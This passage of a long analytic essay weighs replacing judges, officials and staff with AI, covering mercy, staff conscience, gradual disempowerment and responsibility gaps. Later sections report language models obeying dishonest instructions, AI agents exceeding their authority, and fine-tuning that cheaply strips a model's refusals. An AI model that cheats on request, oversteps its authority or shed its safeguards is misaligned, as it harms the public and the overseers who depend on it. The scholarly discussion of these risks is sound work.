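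It is also doubtful whether anyone can punish an AI. Pasquale argues that a robot that frowned when bailiffs seized its assets would only be simulating emotion, because it can't feel regret or dismay at a loss. He cites a warning by Bryson, Diamantis and Grant that companies could use robots with legal personality to shield themselves from liability. Deleting a system that has no interests takes nothing away from it, so the threat of deletion doesn't make it vulnerable in the relevant sense.

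Philosophers disagree about whether an AI could have interests, and the concession about robot defendants leaves room for one that does. Even so, exchanging roles with it would be strange, because its operator could restore it from a copy after deletion, and it is hard to say what a ten-year sentence would mean to something its operator can pause. Currie (2026), in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, holds that people can't empathize with an agent that lacks epistemic states (such as beliefs), values or interests. If this is correct, and a present-day AI judge lacks them, a defendant can't imagine herself in its place either.

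An AI that suffers could in theory meet the requirement that judges share defendants' vulnerability, but it would be perverse to create a new victim for that purpose.

### Whether AI judges could serve the same ends

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that role-reversibility is necessary while judges are human but doubts that it stays necessary once AI replaces them. He sees it as a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. Similarly, the rule that surgeons must scrub their hands serves hygiene, but a robot with sterile instruments could be hygienic without following it.

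Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's own argument suggests some ends to test this on, such as making sure judges take their decisions seriously. People who will never face a punishment may become careless about imposing it, and being exposed to it themselves could help prevent this. Software doesn't get bored, so it may not need this check. It does need others, because its designers may have been careless, for example by never testing it on people like the defendant.

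Role-reversibility also serves equality. If a human judge were immune from prosecution, defendants could justly complain that there was one law for her and another for them. This complaint is weaker against an AI judge because an AI isn't a fellow citizen with a higher rank, as Lechterman observed of an ideal AI ruler. But it still applies to the AI's owners and designers. A company director whose software judges everyone else, but who can get a human judge for himself, has the sort of privilege that role-reversibility would rule out. An automated court would therefore have to judge its owners and designers on the same terms as everyone else.

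Citizens could also keep some self-rule by voting on whether to have an automated court, and by changing its rules or abolishing it if they disliked the results. But this doesn't answer the claim that judging one another has value in itself. If serving on a jury is part of governing ourselves, as singing is part of being in a choir, an AI can't do it for us. A choir that replaces its singers with a recording may sound better, but its members are no longer singing. This argument is more plausible for juries, where citizens do take turns, than for courts with career judges, whose jobs few defendants could have had.

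The disagreement therefore depends on whether role-reversibility matters only for its effects. If it does, Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reply succeeds. If role-reversibility also matters in itself, the reply shows at most that an automated court would lose less than Brennan-Marquez and Henderson suppose.

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that a valid judicial decision has to rest on the right sort of reasons. Even an AI that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions, he argues, would rely on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. This objection to AI judges doesn't depend on vulnerability, so it would apply equally to an AI that could go to prison.

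### Whether software can show mercy

In their 2023 article, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez also connect their principle to mercy, drawing on ancient writers from Anaximander to Seneca. They argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. Vulnerability is linked to mercy because a judge who can imagine having done the same thing as the defendant may be more lenient.

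The claim that a program can't show mercy depends on what mercy is. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, distinguishes justice, which concerns what people deserve, from mercy, which is by definition undeserved and which legal rules can't fully explain. Suppose a sentencing program takes a year off the sentence of anyone who looks after a sick parent. Every defendant who does so is then owed the reduction, and it would be unjust to refuse one of them. Having the program grant the reduction at random wouldn't make it mercy either.

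This reasoning works fairly well against a program that follows explicit rules, but less well against a language model that reads a defendant's whole plea and recommends leniency for reasons its designers never wrote down. To deny that the model is merciful, a critic would have to say that it feels nothing for the defendant or that it has no claim against her to give up. The second reason may also rule out human judges, who act for the public and have no personal claim either. The lecture summary's claim that mercy is "far harder to automate" than justice is more cautious than the 2023 claim and easier to defend.

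Some theorists think courts shouldn't show mercy at all. Gray (2024), in *Mercy in Context*, cites the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy, who calls mercy a vice born of "morally dangerous sentimentality", and the legal scholar Dan Markel. Markel objects that mercy gives an offender less punishment than she deserves, treats other offenders unequally and denies voters the results of the democratic process. If these critics are right, being unable to show mercy makes a court better. Gray also lists many defenders of mercy, including Martha Nussbaum and Antony Duff.

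Some of what people call mercy corrects a rule that is too harsh. The paper *Mercy* gives the example of a prisoner named Jones, whose sentence President Obama reduced in 2015 to the 16 years she had already served. He did the same for dozens of other non-violent drug offenders that day, on the ground that the punishment didn't fit the crime. Software might help with such corrections by searching for sentences out of proportion to the offence.

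The example also shows that someone other than the person who imposed a sentence can reduce it. A country could automate sentencing and leave pardons to a human, although a president or a small board can read only a limited number of petitions. Having a human decide also doesn't guarantee mercy. According to a commentary from the Cato Institute, a think tank, mercy in the United States is now left to prosecutors negotiating guilty pleas, who too often prove heartless. For a legal system to be merciful, someone must have the time to consider mercy as well as the power to grant it.

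### Bearing the moral weight

The philosopher Christine Susienka thinks that people lose something when an AI decides about them, even if the decision is correct and no leniency is called for. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), she uses the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term "recognition respect" for the respect that people are owed simply because they are human moral agents. When a court sentences someone to life in prison, recognition respect requires a person who understands what the sentence will mean for the defendant's particular life, endorses the decision and tells the defendant about it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.

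Judges have duties to the defendants in their courtrooms, and doctors to their patients, whether or not anything goes wrong, so failing in these duties is a different problem from having nobody answer for mistakes. A judge who reads out an AI's sentence without making the judgement her own has failed in such a duty, even if she would have chosen the same sentence. Susienka thinks an AI can't take over the duty because it lacks self-consciousness, emotions and the shared vulnerability that can give rise to compassion, though it may pursue goals and respond to its surroundings.

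She adds that an AI works from statistics about other people, whereas a defendant deserves to be judged on their own case. This argument is less persuasive because human judges also rely on what they have seen other defendants do, and a system that reads the whole file may take in more about the defendant than a judge who skims it. The objection is strong against a risk score that uses a defendant's postcode, but much weaker against software in general.

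Susienka also considers how handing decisions over affects the people who do it. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to one person after another may begin to doubt the law, and jurors sometimes refuse to convict under a law they think unjust. If nobody has to face these cases, people may stop asking whether the laws are good. An automated court could prompt the same question by publishing figures on its sentences, but people can ignore figures more easily than a defendant in front of them.

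van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, makes a related argument about how judges see people. Seeing a defendant as a person with a rich inner life takes continuing effort, because nobody can settle once and for all what another person is like. People often fail at it. Non-autistic people, for example, have long misread autistic people's expressions as meaningless, and van Grunsven mentions similar failures towards disabled and Black people. She argues that modern law at its best helps people to see one another better, and that AI threatens this, although it might also help in some ways.

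The same failures are a problem for anyone who relies on shared vulnerability, because being exposed to the same punishment doesn't guarantee that one person will understand another. A non-autistic judge and an autistic defendant can both be imprisoned, but the judge may still take the defendant's flat voice for a lack of remorse. Some people might reasonably prefer a machine for this reason. Susienka accepts that those who have suffered biased treatment may want one and would let them have it, and she allows that an AI may sometimes be the best option overall.

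A more serious difficulty is that many human officials don't bear the moral weight of their decisions either. A clerk who refuses forty claims in a morning can't give much thought to what each refusal will do to the claimant. Susienka says recognition fails when responsibility is so diffuse that nobody feels it, as seems to happen in much ordinary bureaucracy. A right to a human decision would then be worth little without limits on clerks' caseloads.

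Susienka's argument might also allow more automation than she would like. Officials who studied an AI's recommendation, met the person concerned and adopted the decision as their own would seem to bear its weight. Susienka doubts this would last, because officials would be under pressure to accept the AI's output and would feel less responsible for it. But this is a prediction about how reviewers behave, which an institution with enough time and staff might prove wrong.

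### From criminal courts to benefit offices and shops

All three arguments are strongest in a criminal trial. The court acts in the name of the public, the verdict calls for judgement, and the defendant may lose years of her life. The case against an automated court may still not be absolute, since human jurors sometimes convict innocent people. But supporters of such a court would have to show a large gain in accuracy, and it would be better to first try making human jurors more accurate, for example by using software to check the evidence they hear.

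Pasquale applies the self-rule argument to public agencies. He thinks claimants are owed a hearing before someone who can understand from experience the hardship of losing benefits. Citing the American case *Morgan v. United States*, he adds that whoever hears a case must also decide it, so it isn't enough for staff to collect information for a machine. In one respect a benefits office satisfies role-reversibility better than a criminal court does, because a caseworker on a modest salary is probably more likely to end up claiming benefits than a judge is to end up in prison.

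Much of the office's work, however, requires no judgement. A claimant loses nothing of value if software works out her housing payment from her rent, or approves a claim that meets every condition. The argument applies to adverse decisions that need judgement, such as whether she had good cause to miss an appointment or lied about living alone. The harm from these decisions is also usually easier to reverse than the harm from imprisonment, and a faster system may help families who would otherwise wait months for money. Having a human hear her appeal afresh could therefore largely meet the argument's requirement, so long as her payments continue until then. If they stop at once, the software's decision could leave her unable to pay that month's rent before a human hears her appeal.

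The argument from self-rule has little force in the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy. Some human decisions there aren't role-reversible either, since an Emirati official who refuses a foreign worker's permit will never need one himself. The arguments from mercy and recognition don't depend on democracy, and they apply to that worker as much as to anyone.

They also extend further into the private sector. A shop doesn't judge its customers in the public's name, so self-rule gives no reason to object to an automatic till, and nobody needs recognition or mercy to buy bread. But one of Susienka's examples is a refusal to cover life-saving treatment, which is often a private insurer's decision. A bank can show something like mercy when it gives a borrower who has lost his job another three months to pay. Even a shop makes such a decision if its cameras identify a customer as a thief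 and it bans her from every branch. She could reasonably ask to speak to someone who knows what it would be like to be wrongly accused.

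## Whether human staff keep an institution from doing harm

Role-reversibility is a reason to want human deciders even if they never prevent any harm. Many people who want to keep humans in public institutions have a more practical reason. They believe staff prevent some of the harm an institution would otherwise do. If they are right, an institution that replaces its staff with software loses some protection even if the software makes fewer mistakes.

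Suppose a minister orders a benefits office to stop paying claimants in a district that voted against the government. Staff who live in the district or have parents there might resist because they are exposed to the harm too. Staff might also act on conscience by refusing the order, delaying it or reporting it to a newspaper. The minister also depends on them. He can't stop several thousand payments by himself, so he has to avoid orders that would make too many of his staff walk out. This dependence can restrain him even without conscience, since a clerk who walks out for fear of prosecution obstructs him as much as one who objects on principle.

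### Sons of draft age and judges' daughters

Exposure to a decision's harms is hard to study because the people who would suffer them usually differ from other people in many ways. Two American studies avoid this problem by using the sex of decision-makers' children, which is close to random.

*No Kin In The Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2017) examines votes on conscription in the US Congress during the two world wars and the wars in Korea and Vietnam. Because the draft took only men, a legislator with a draft-age son had more to lose than one with a daughter that age. Across 140 votes and 2,287 legislators, those with draft-age sons were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription. Average support was 58%, so an effect of this size would still leave about half of them voting for a draft that could take their own sons.

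Having a son at risk might have taught these legislators how war harms families, or they might simply have wanted to protect him. To tell the difference, McGuirk and colleagues looked at how votes changed when a legislator's youngest son became too old for the draft. A legislator who had learned how war harms families would still know it afterward. But the average legislator was 12.7 percentage points more likely to vote for conscription a year after the son aged out than a year before, which suggests self-interest.

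*Identifying Judicial Empathy* (Glynn and Sen, 2015) covers 224 judges on the US Courts of Appeals and 990 cases about women's rights, mostly employment discrimination. Among judges with the same number of children, those with at least one daughter voted at least partly for the woman's side in about 7 percentage points more of their cases than those with only sons. The gap between Republican and Democratic appointees was 15 to 17 points. Among judges with one child, having a daughter made a difference of 16%, according to the legal news site Above the Law, but only 21 of the judges had one child.

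Learning seems to explain the effect of having a daughter better than self-interest does. The effect came mostly from Republican men, who may have had the most to learn about pregnancy discrimination or harassment at work, and having more than one daughter did not increase it. Female judges are directly exposed to sex discrimination, yet in some of Glynn and Sen's models they were slightly less likely than comparable men to vote for the woman's side. The sample included only 38 women, so this estimate is very uncertain, and earlier research that Glynn and Sen cite found that female judges do vote differently in such cases.

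Both studies are good evidence that exposure changes decisions, but neither shows that it improves them. McGuirk and colleagues regard their result as a failure of representation, because legislators were putting their families ahead of their voters. The draft was popular during the First World War, when legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election. A defender of exposure could reply that the legislators without sons at risk were the ones ignoring the costs. The study measures the gap between the two groups, which doesn't establish which group voted well. Similarly, a woman suing her employer has reason to want a judge with a daughter, but the employer could fairly complain that his case depended on the judge's children.

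The legislators in the study were setting a rule, and they would have been just as exposed to it if software had then chosen the conscripts. To keep this protection, an institution needs its rules to be written by people who must live under them, but it doesn't need a human to decide each case. Automating the judges' work would lose more. But if daughters mainly teach judges about other people's lives, an institution could get some of that knowledge in other ways, for example by having women who have brought discrimination claims test the software.

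### The case for officials who can disobey

The legal scholar Michael Livermore defends conscience in The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*. He sets aside bias, mistakes and secrecy, many of which better design could fix, and argues that even excellent software might be too efficient for a liberal democracy. Livermore thinks officials should resist even an elected government by raising objections, demanding justification and working slowly on decisions they oppose, because this gives everyone time to notice a hasty or tyrannical order. The usual view is that officials should faithfully carry out what the elected government wants.

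Suppose a minister orders a benefits office to stop payments. Software could do it overnight, but a caseworker might ask for the order's legal basis in writing. Her manager sends the question to the department's lawyers, who take two weeks over it, and by then a local newspaper has heard about the order. Nobody has openly refused, but the minister now has to explain himself in public.

Livermore uses "algocracy" more narrowly than Danaher, to mean the use of algorithms to support institutions still made up of people. He uses "algoarchy" for institutions where nobody is left who could resist. He doesn't think a human in the loop is enough to prevent algoarchy, because isolated workers who click "approve" all day have only formal control. They need colleagues to argue with and some prospect of changing the decision.

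Officials can obstruct good orders as well as bad ones. After the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, officials in the South kept many schools segregated for more than a decade by delaying. Slow procedures also hurt claimants who are waiting for money they are owed. Livermore accepts that some government functions can be automated more than others, but he gives no general way to tell useful resistance from obstruction. One partial solution would be to automate favourable decisions and require several people to cooperate in adverse ones. A government could then help people quickly but would meet resistance when it tried to take something from them.

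Hartzog and Silbey, in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, go further than Livermore. They use "institutions" to mean the shared norms and practices of a field such as law or journalism, and they argue that AI damages these by eroding expertise, cutting short decision-making, and isolating people from one another. All three affect whether staff can resist a bad decision. Officials have to know the work well to recognise one, and junior staff may never learn it if software handles the ordinary cases. Automation also removes moments when someone would have stopped to think or disagree. And people who rarely talk to their colleagues are less likely to discover that others share their doubts.

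Hartzog and Silbey call current AI systems "a death sentence" for civic institutions and expect even the best uses to do damage, which seems too strong. They describe a proposal by Schmitz and Bryson to use AI only where humans remain clearly accountable and staff can check that the system works, but reply mainly that people under pressure to save time or money will weaken such safeguards. That fear is reasonable, but it is a prediction, and some organisations resist such pressure better than others. Hartzog and Silbey also admit that many institutions were fragile and ineffective before AI arrived.

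### Albania's AI procurement system

Livermore's main example is a hard case for his argument, because the discretion of human officials is a large part of the problem in Albanian procurement. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama gave the title of minister to Diella, a chatbot that had helped citizens use the government's online portal. He said it would take over public procurement and make it free of corruption. Livermore thinks greater automation may be defensible here, since matching bids to requirements looks like a technical task. But he points out that procurement can also be political. Officials who can award contracts independently can respond to local communities and form alliances that challenge the governing coalition, and a system designed to stop favouritism might also prevent them from doing this.

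A year later, Diella had automated very little. The head of the procurement agency said the project was "still in development" and its technical specifications were barely finished, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, an EFE news agency report in El País. Diella has no staff or budget of its own. AKSHI, the state's information technology agency, built and runs it. Anti-corruption prosecutors now accuse senior managers at AKSHI of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. No court has convicted any of them, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, according to *OCCRP*, 24 Orë's account of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project.

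The government's plans are still inconsistent. In November 2026 Rama told a forum in Paris that he wanted procurement to be done entirely with AI, according to 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* describes a more modest plan, in which AI analyses risks and prepares documents, and Diella keeps a file on each business so that bidders don't have to collect paperwork. Officials would presumably still award the contracts under this plan. A director at AKSHI had earlier indicated that Diella would not handle procurement alone, according to McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*.

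Full automation would shift the opportunity for bribery from the officials who compare bids to whoever controls the software and its data. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, says in ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) that an AI is only as reliable as the people who manage it. A briber might then need to corrupt one agency instead of dozens of officials, but auditors would also have only one system to inspect.

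The known resistance in the AKSHI case came from outside the agency. A technology entrepreneur had filed complaints about more than a dozen of its tenders. He says that in August 2025 men with a police siren abducted him, put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew the complaints. Prosecutors suspect the group that benefited from the tenders. Competitors and prosecutors could still challenge an automated tender if they could see how the system had compared the bids. People outside an institution can therefore help restrain it, and when the institution is corrupt they may do so better than its staff.

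### When leaders need many people's cooperation

Dependence on human staff has worked against people trying to seize a whole state. In March 1920 a group of German officers and nationalists occupied Berlin and declared a new government under Wolfgang Kapp. Senior civil servants refused to work for it, the central bank refused to give it money, and a general strike stopped the city. Kapp had enough soldiers to take the ministries but couldn't run them, and he gave up after four days.

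*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states do much of what they do for their people because they depend on them. Elections matter, but governments also need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff the offices. Even a dictator needs people to run his security services. If a government mistreats the population its soldiers come from, the soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders.

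AI could weaken all of these constraints together. If software did most of the work in the economy, the state would get less of its revenue from taxing workers and would have less reason to keep them educated and content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which get most of their revenue from sources such as oil and tend to respond less to their citizens. The United Arab Emirates, which has no personal income tax, is often given as an example. Automated surveillance and policing would also make protest less effective. AI officials that stay under control would appeal to rulers because they don't take bribes, build up their own power or object on principle. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such a state might have less crime and better services. People could be content with it for years and discover that they had lost their influence only when they needed to change something.

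Some of the steps described in *Gradual Disempowerment* may not happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of it and similar scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while human influence declines. A society whose institutions were failing might not be able to keep building better systems. The state would also come to depend on outsiders such as the engineers who maintain its software and the firms that supply chips and electricity. They could refuse to cooperate, as Kapp's civil servants did. But there would be far fewer of them, which would make them easier to pay or threaten, and some would be foreign companies with no particular loyalty to the public.

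This argument is hard to apply to a single institution, because automating one licensing office takes away almost none of the public's leverage. The same is true of every agency taken alone, but the leverage can still disappear once enough of them have automated. One useful test is what the staff could stop by refusing to work. A government can survive a museum strike for months, but it would soon be in trouble without its police, tax collectors or payments staff. The case for keeping people is therefore strongest in those services, even where software would do the daily work better.

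### How often people obey

The main evidence against relying on conscience is how often people do as they are told. In an experiment at Yale that the psychologist Stanley Milgram published in 1963, a researcher told 40 men to give another man a stronger electric shock each time he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the victim was working for Milgram. Twenty-six of the 40 men continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts, even after the victim had pounded on the wall and stopped answering.

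Milgram's *Obedience to Authority* (1974) describes many variations of his electric shock experiment. When two other supposed volunteers refused to go on, only 4 of 40 participants continued to the end. When two researchers gave contradictory orders, nobody did. But when someone else pressed the switch and the participant only read out the test questions, 37 of 40 stayed to the end. Many offices resemble this last version, since one person drafts a letter, another approves it and a third stops the payment. The version in which two volunteers refused supports Livermore's view that staff need to see one another object.

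Later researchers have questioned how much Milgram's experiments showed. Gina Perry, who went through his recordings and papers for *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012), found that the experimenter often departed from the script to press people to continue, and that many participants suspected a trick. In 2020 she and three colleagues analysed an unpublished study from Milgram's archive and found that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. Jerry Burger still found a lot of obedience in his partial replication (2009). He stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and 70% of participants were ready to go further, compared with about 82% in the matching version of Milgram's experiment.

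The psychologists Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher think the participants who continued were mostly trying to help with what they took to be valuable science. They point out that participants tended to stop when the researcher told them they had no choice. On this view, conscience is most likely to fail in staff who believe in their institution's purpose, such as investigators who are proud of catching benefit cheats.

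Some writers have drawn similar lessons from the Holocaust. Hannah Arendt's *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) portrays Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps, as a careerist who never thought about what his work meant for its victims. The historian Bettina Stangneth has since used Eichmann's writings and interviews from Argentina to show that he was a committed Nazi, so he is a poor example of an official without convictions. Zygmunt Bauman's argument in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989) depends less on one man's character. He argued that a modern bureaucracy divides work so finely that officials judge themselves by how well they do their own part, and that it keeps them far from the people they harm. If he is right, adding staff can make an institution less humane.

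Distance from the victims doesn't fully explain why staff take part in harm. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes a battalion of German reserve policemen who were ordered to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village, in 1942. Before the shooting began, their commander let men who didn't feel up to it step aside. About a dozen of nearly 500 did so. Others dropped out once it started, but most carried on. Human staff also worked in the agencies responsible for the Dutch and Australian benefit scandals.

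Arendt's book also describes a successful refusal. When the Nazis tried to deport the Jews of Denmark in 1943, Danish officials and much of the public openly opposed it. Arendt thought this had made some of the German officials stationed there unwilling to carry out their orders. Most of Denmark's Jews escaped to Sweden. Conscience seems to be a much stronger protection when people can see others refuse than when each person has to act alone.

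### Dishonest instructions given to people and language models

Low rates of refusal among people don't show that software would do any better. Nils Köbis and colleagues compared the two in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in Nature in 2025. In one task, participants earned more money by reporting higher rolls of a die. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead have a machine report for them and give it just a general goal, ranging from accuracy to profit, only 12 to 16% chose full honesty.

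In further experiments, participants wrote instructions for either another person or a language model. The human agents carried out fully dishonest instructions in only about 25 to 40 percent of cases, even though they lost money by refusing. The models obeyed in a clear majority of cases, and some almost always did. Warnings against cheating made the models obey less often but usually didn't stop them completely. The warnings worked best when they explicitly prohibited the specific kind of cheating involved.

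This study is better evidence about ordinary office work than Milgram's experiments, because no authority stood over the human agents and the wrong was small. It suggests that people refuse fairly often when they risk little by refusing. But these people had no boss who could dismiss them, and they weren't doing the same task for the hundredth time. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers can train newer ones to refuse more. The study therefore shows that software doesn't automatically show the restraint of the people it replaces, but leaves open whether developers could build that restraint in.

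### Whether developers can build refusal into software

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a constitution in 2026 that sets out how the models should think and behave. In it, the company shares Kulveit and colleagues' concern that AI could free leaders from needing many people's cooperation. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

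Claude may resist in fewer ways than a human official can. It may refuse openly and explain its objection, but it should not sabotage a task or secretly do it badly. Under its constitution, it should also rule out, for now, reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because Anthropic doesn't yet trust its judgement enough. These limits are understandable, since a model that acts on its own moral conclusions could do serious harm if it is mistaken, and AI agents have already exceeded their authority in some businesses. But they exclude much of what Livermore values. A minister whose software refuses an order may be the only person who knows about the refusal, whereas a caseworker could have told her colleagues or a newspaper.

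In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose a more definite standard, under which developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when users order them. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and will break the law for them. They worry especially about henchmen in government, where human officials' unwillingness to break the law now protects the public. If it is illegal to stop benefits because of how people voted, a law-following agent would refuse the minister's order, and a court could later check whether the refusal was right.

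A legal standard is easier to check than a moral one, and it doesn't let a company impose its idea of right and wrong on a ministry. But it doesn't protect against bad laws. Eichmann told his judges that he had obeyed the law as well as his orders. A minister with a majority in parliament could first pass a law allowing him to cut the payments, and the agent would then cut them, whereas some human officials would still object.

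Both proposals also face the problem that copies of one model tend to behave alike. Anthropic's constitution warns that copies make highly correlated choices, so a consistent mistake adds up. Among human staff, a few usually refuse, and their example can move others. A thousand copies of a model given the same order are likely to respond in nearly the same way. This can be an advantage if they refuse, because a thousand refusals would hinder a minister more than a dozen stubborn clerks would. But he could also try different wordings in private until one worked, then send it to every office at once. A clerk who has refused once will remember and may be suspicious of the next request, but copies that refused earlier can't warn the others unless someone designs the system to keep a record.

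The software's behaviour also depends on whoever trains it. Anthropic can rewrite its constitution, which applies to its general models and allows for specialised ones trained differently. A government could also train its own model or alter one that anyone can download. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of an OpenAI model's tendency to refuse harmful requests by training it further on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Developers have improved their defences since, but anyone with full control of a model can still retrain it. A leader can replace human staff as well, but finding thousands of willing people takes time, and the public will probably notice.

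A ministry could reduce the first problem by using models from several developers, though these may still fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Dealing with the second problem would require giving the power to retrain the software to a body outside the ministry, perhaps a court or an independent regulator. That body would also need to be notified automatically whenever the software refused an order, so that a minister couldn't hide the refusal.

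## Finding who answers when an institution has no human managers

Any institution will sometimes injure people it is supposed to serve, because neither conscientious staff nor well-trained software can prevent every harm. An injured person may want an explanation, compensation or someone to blame, and she can get one without the others. A hospital may compensate a patient for a failed operation without telling her what went wrong. An inquiry may explain a train crash in detail and find nobody at fault.

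Suppose an AI agent runs a bookkeeping company without human managers, and the company files tax returns for 1,000 small firms. One year the agent misreads a new rule, every return is wrong, and each firm has to pay a $1,500 penalty. The customers would want to know how this happened and to get their money back. Some may also want a person to blame, and it isn't obvious who that could be.

### Harm that nobody controlled or foresaw

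The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He began with the ordinary view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know how it behaves and can control it. A factory owner is responsible when a press crushes a worker's hand, because she knew what the press could do and could have fitted a guard. But a machine that learns from experience may follow rules that no engineer wrote or could have predicted. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to hold its maker or operator responsible for what it then does, so society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

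This argument overlooks that people can be to blame for a mistake even if they couldn't have predicted that particular one. The owner of the bookkeeping company could have known that the agent would misread some rule sooner or later, even though she couldn't have known which. If she never tested it on last year's returns, she took an unreasonable risk with her customers' money, and they can blame her for that. A gap in responsibility remains when everyone took reasonable care and the harm happened anyway. This also happens with bridges and medicines, though learning systems may well make it more common.

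Compensation depends much less on fault. Employers often have to pay for harm that their employees do at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A company can also owe money for its software's mistake when no employee made one. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline suggested to a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and it ordered the airline to pay.

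Finding someone to blame is harder. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher describes a "retribution gap". When something terrible happens, people look for someone who deserves to suffer for it, and many philosophers think they are right to. As robots cause more of the harm, people will more often find only a machine, which can't deserve punishment, or a designer who did nothing bad enough to deserve it. Danaher worries that they will then punish scapegoats or lose faith in the law. He adds that anyone who already thinks retribution is a poor basis for punishment might welcome the change.

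How much this matters depends on the harm. Most of the bookkeeping customers would probably settle for $1,500, but if an automated ambulance service left a child to die, the parents would not feel that a cheque resolved the matter.

### Blame in large organisations

Organisations run by people have a similar problem. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called it "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible. One common answer is to blame whoever is at the top, who may have known nothing about it. Another is to blame the whole organisation, which treats the clerk who objected like the manager who ignored her. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what they contributed, and to ask whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. This is fairer,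 but investigators first have to reconstruct who did what.

Hannah Arendt was more pessimistic. In *On Violence* (1970) she called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" and thought it could be the most tyrannical kind of government, because no one is left to answer for what it does. She was writing about offices with thousands of employees, but her phrase would be literally true of an institution with nobody in any of the five places.

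Dan Davies, a former Bank of England economist, gives a more practical account in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). In one of his examples, staff of the airline KLM at Schiphol airport put 440 squirrels through a shredder in 1999 because the animals had arrived without the right import papers. The staff were following instructions, and whoever wrote the rules had presumably never pictured this. Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which a rule determines the decision, the employee in front of you can't change it, and the person who wrote the rule never hears from you. He thinks managers often find this convenient because it protects them from anger, but it also stops them from learning that a rule has gone wrong.

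An AI agent could make a very effective accountability sink, since it can apologise to customers all day without having the power to change anything. But an agent's log can record every step, whereas Thompson's investigators have to rely on emails and fading memories. The log would show that the bookkeeping agent misread the rule on a certain morning. The problem of many hands would remain, because someone would still have to divide responsibility among the owner who bought the agent without testing it and two outside firms, one that trained the model and one that adapted it for tax work.

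### Accepting responsibility in advance

If no one would otherwise be responsible for a harm, someone can agree beforehand to answer for it. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed this for autonomous weapons in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015). A senior officer would accept responsibility for whatever the weapon does, even if the officer did not cause the harm, and the army couldn't use the weapon until someone had agreed. Politicians already do something like this. Lord Carrington resigned as British foreign secretary after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, though the official inquiry later found the government was not to blame for the invasion.

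Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson apply a similar idea to public offices in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025). They use "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility disappears because people treat the software as responsible. They argue that these result from choices about how to design the system and the office around it, so an office can avoid them. They set three conditions for using AI. The first two, which Hartzog and Silbey also discuss, are clear human accountability and staff who can check the software. The third is that an office leave AI out wherever it would make the office worse at carrying out legislation faithfully or governing for the long term. They think AI that meets these conditions could even make a bureaucracy easier for outsiders to understand.

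This answer works well for a ministry that keeps a minister and some expert staff. It works less well for a company with no employees, because nobody inside could do the checking. An outside auditor might do it, if the owner had to pay for one and couldn't choose a lenient one.

An owner can accept a duty to explain harm and compensate for it, but she can't become guilty of causing it just by signing a form. Similarly, a woman who guarantees her brother's loan owes the bank money if he doesn't pay, but she isn't the one who defaulted. The owner can, however, become guilty of neglecting the duties she accepted. If she promised to read the agent's error reports every week and never opened them, her customers have good reason to blame her. Accepting responsibility in advance can therefore turn some harms that would have been nobody's fault into ordinary negligence.

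The person who accepts responsibility also needs the power to inspect the system and stop it. Otherwise the institution has only appointed someone in advance to take the blame for failures she can't prevent, which can also happen to human reviewers.

### Giving reasons

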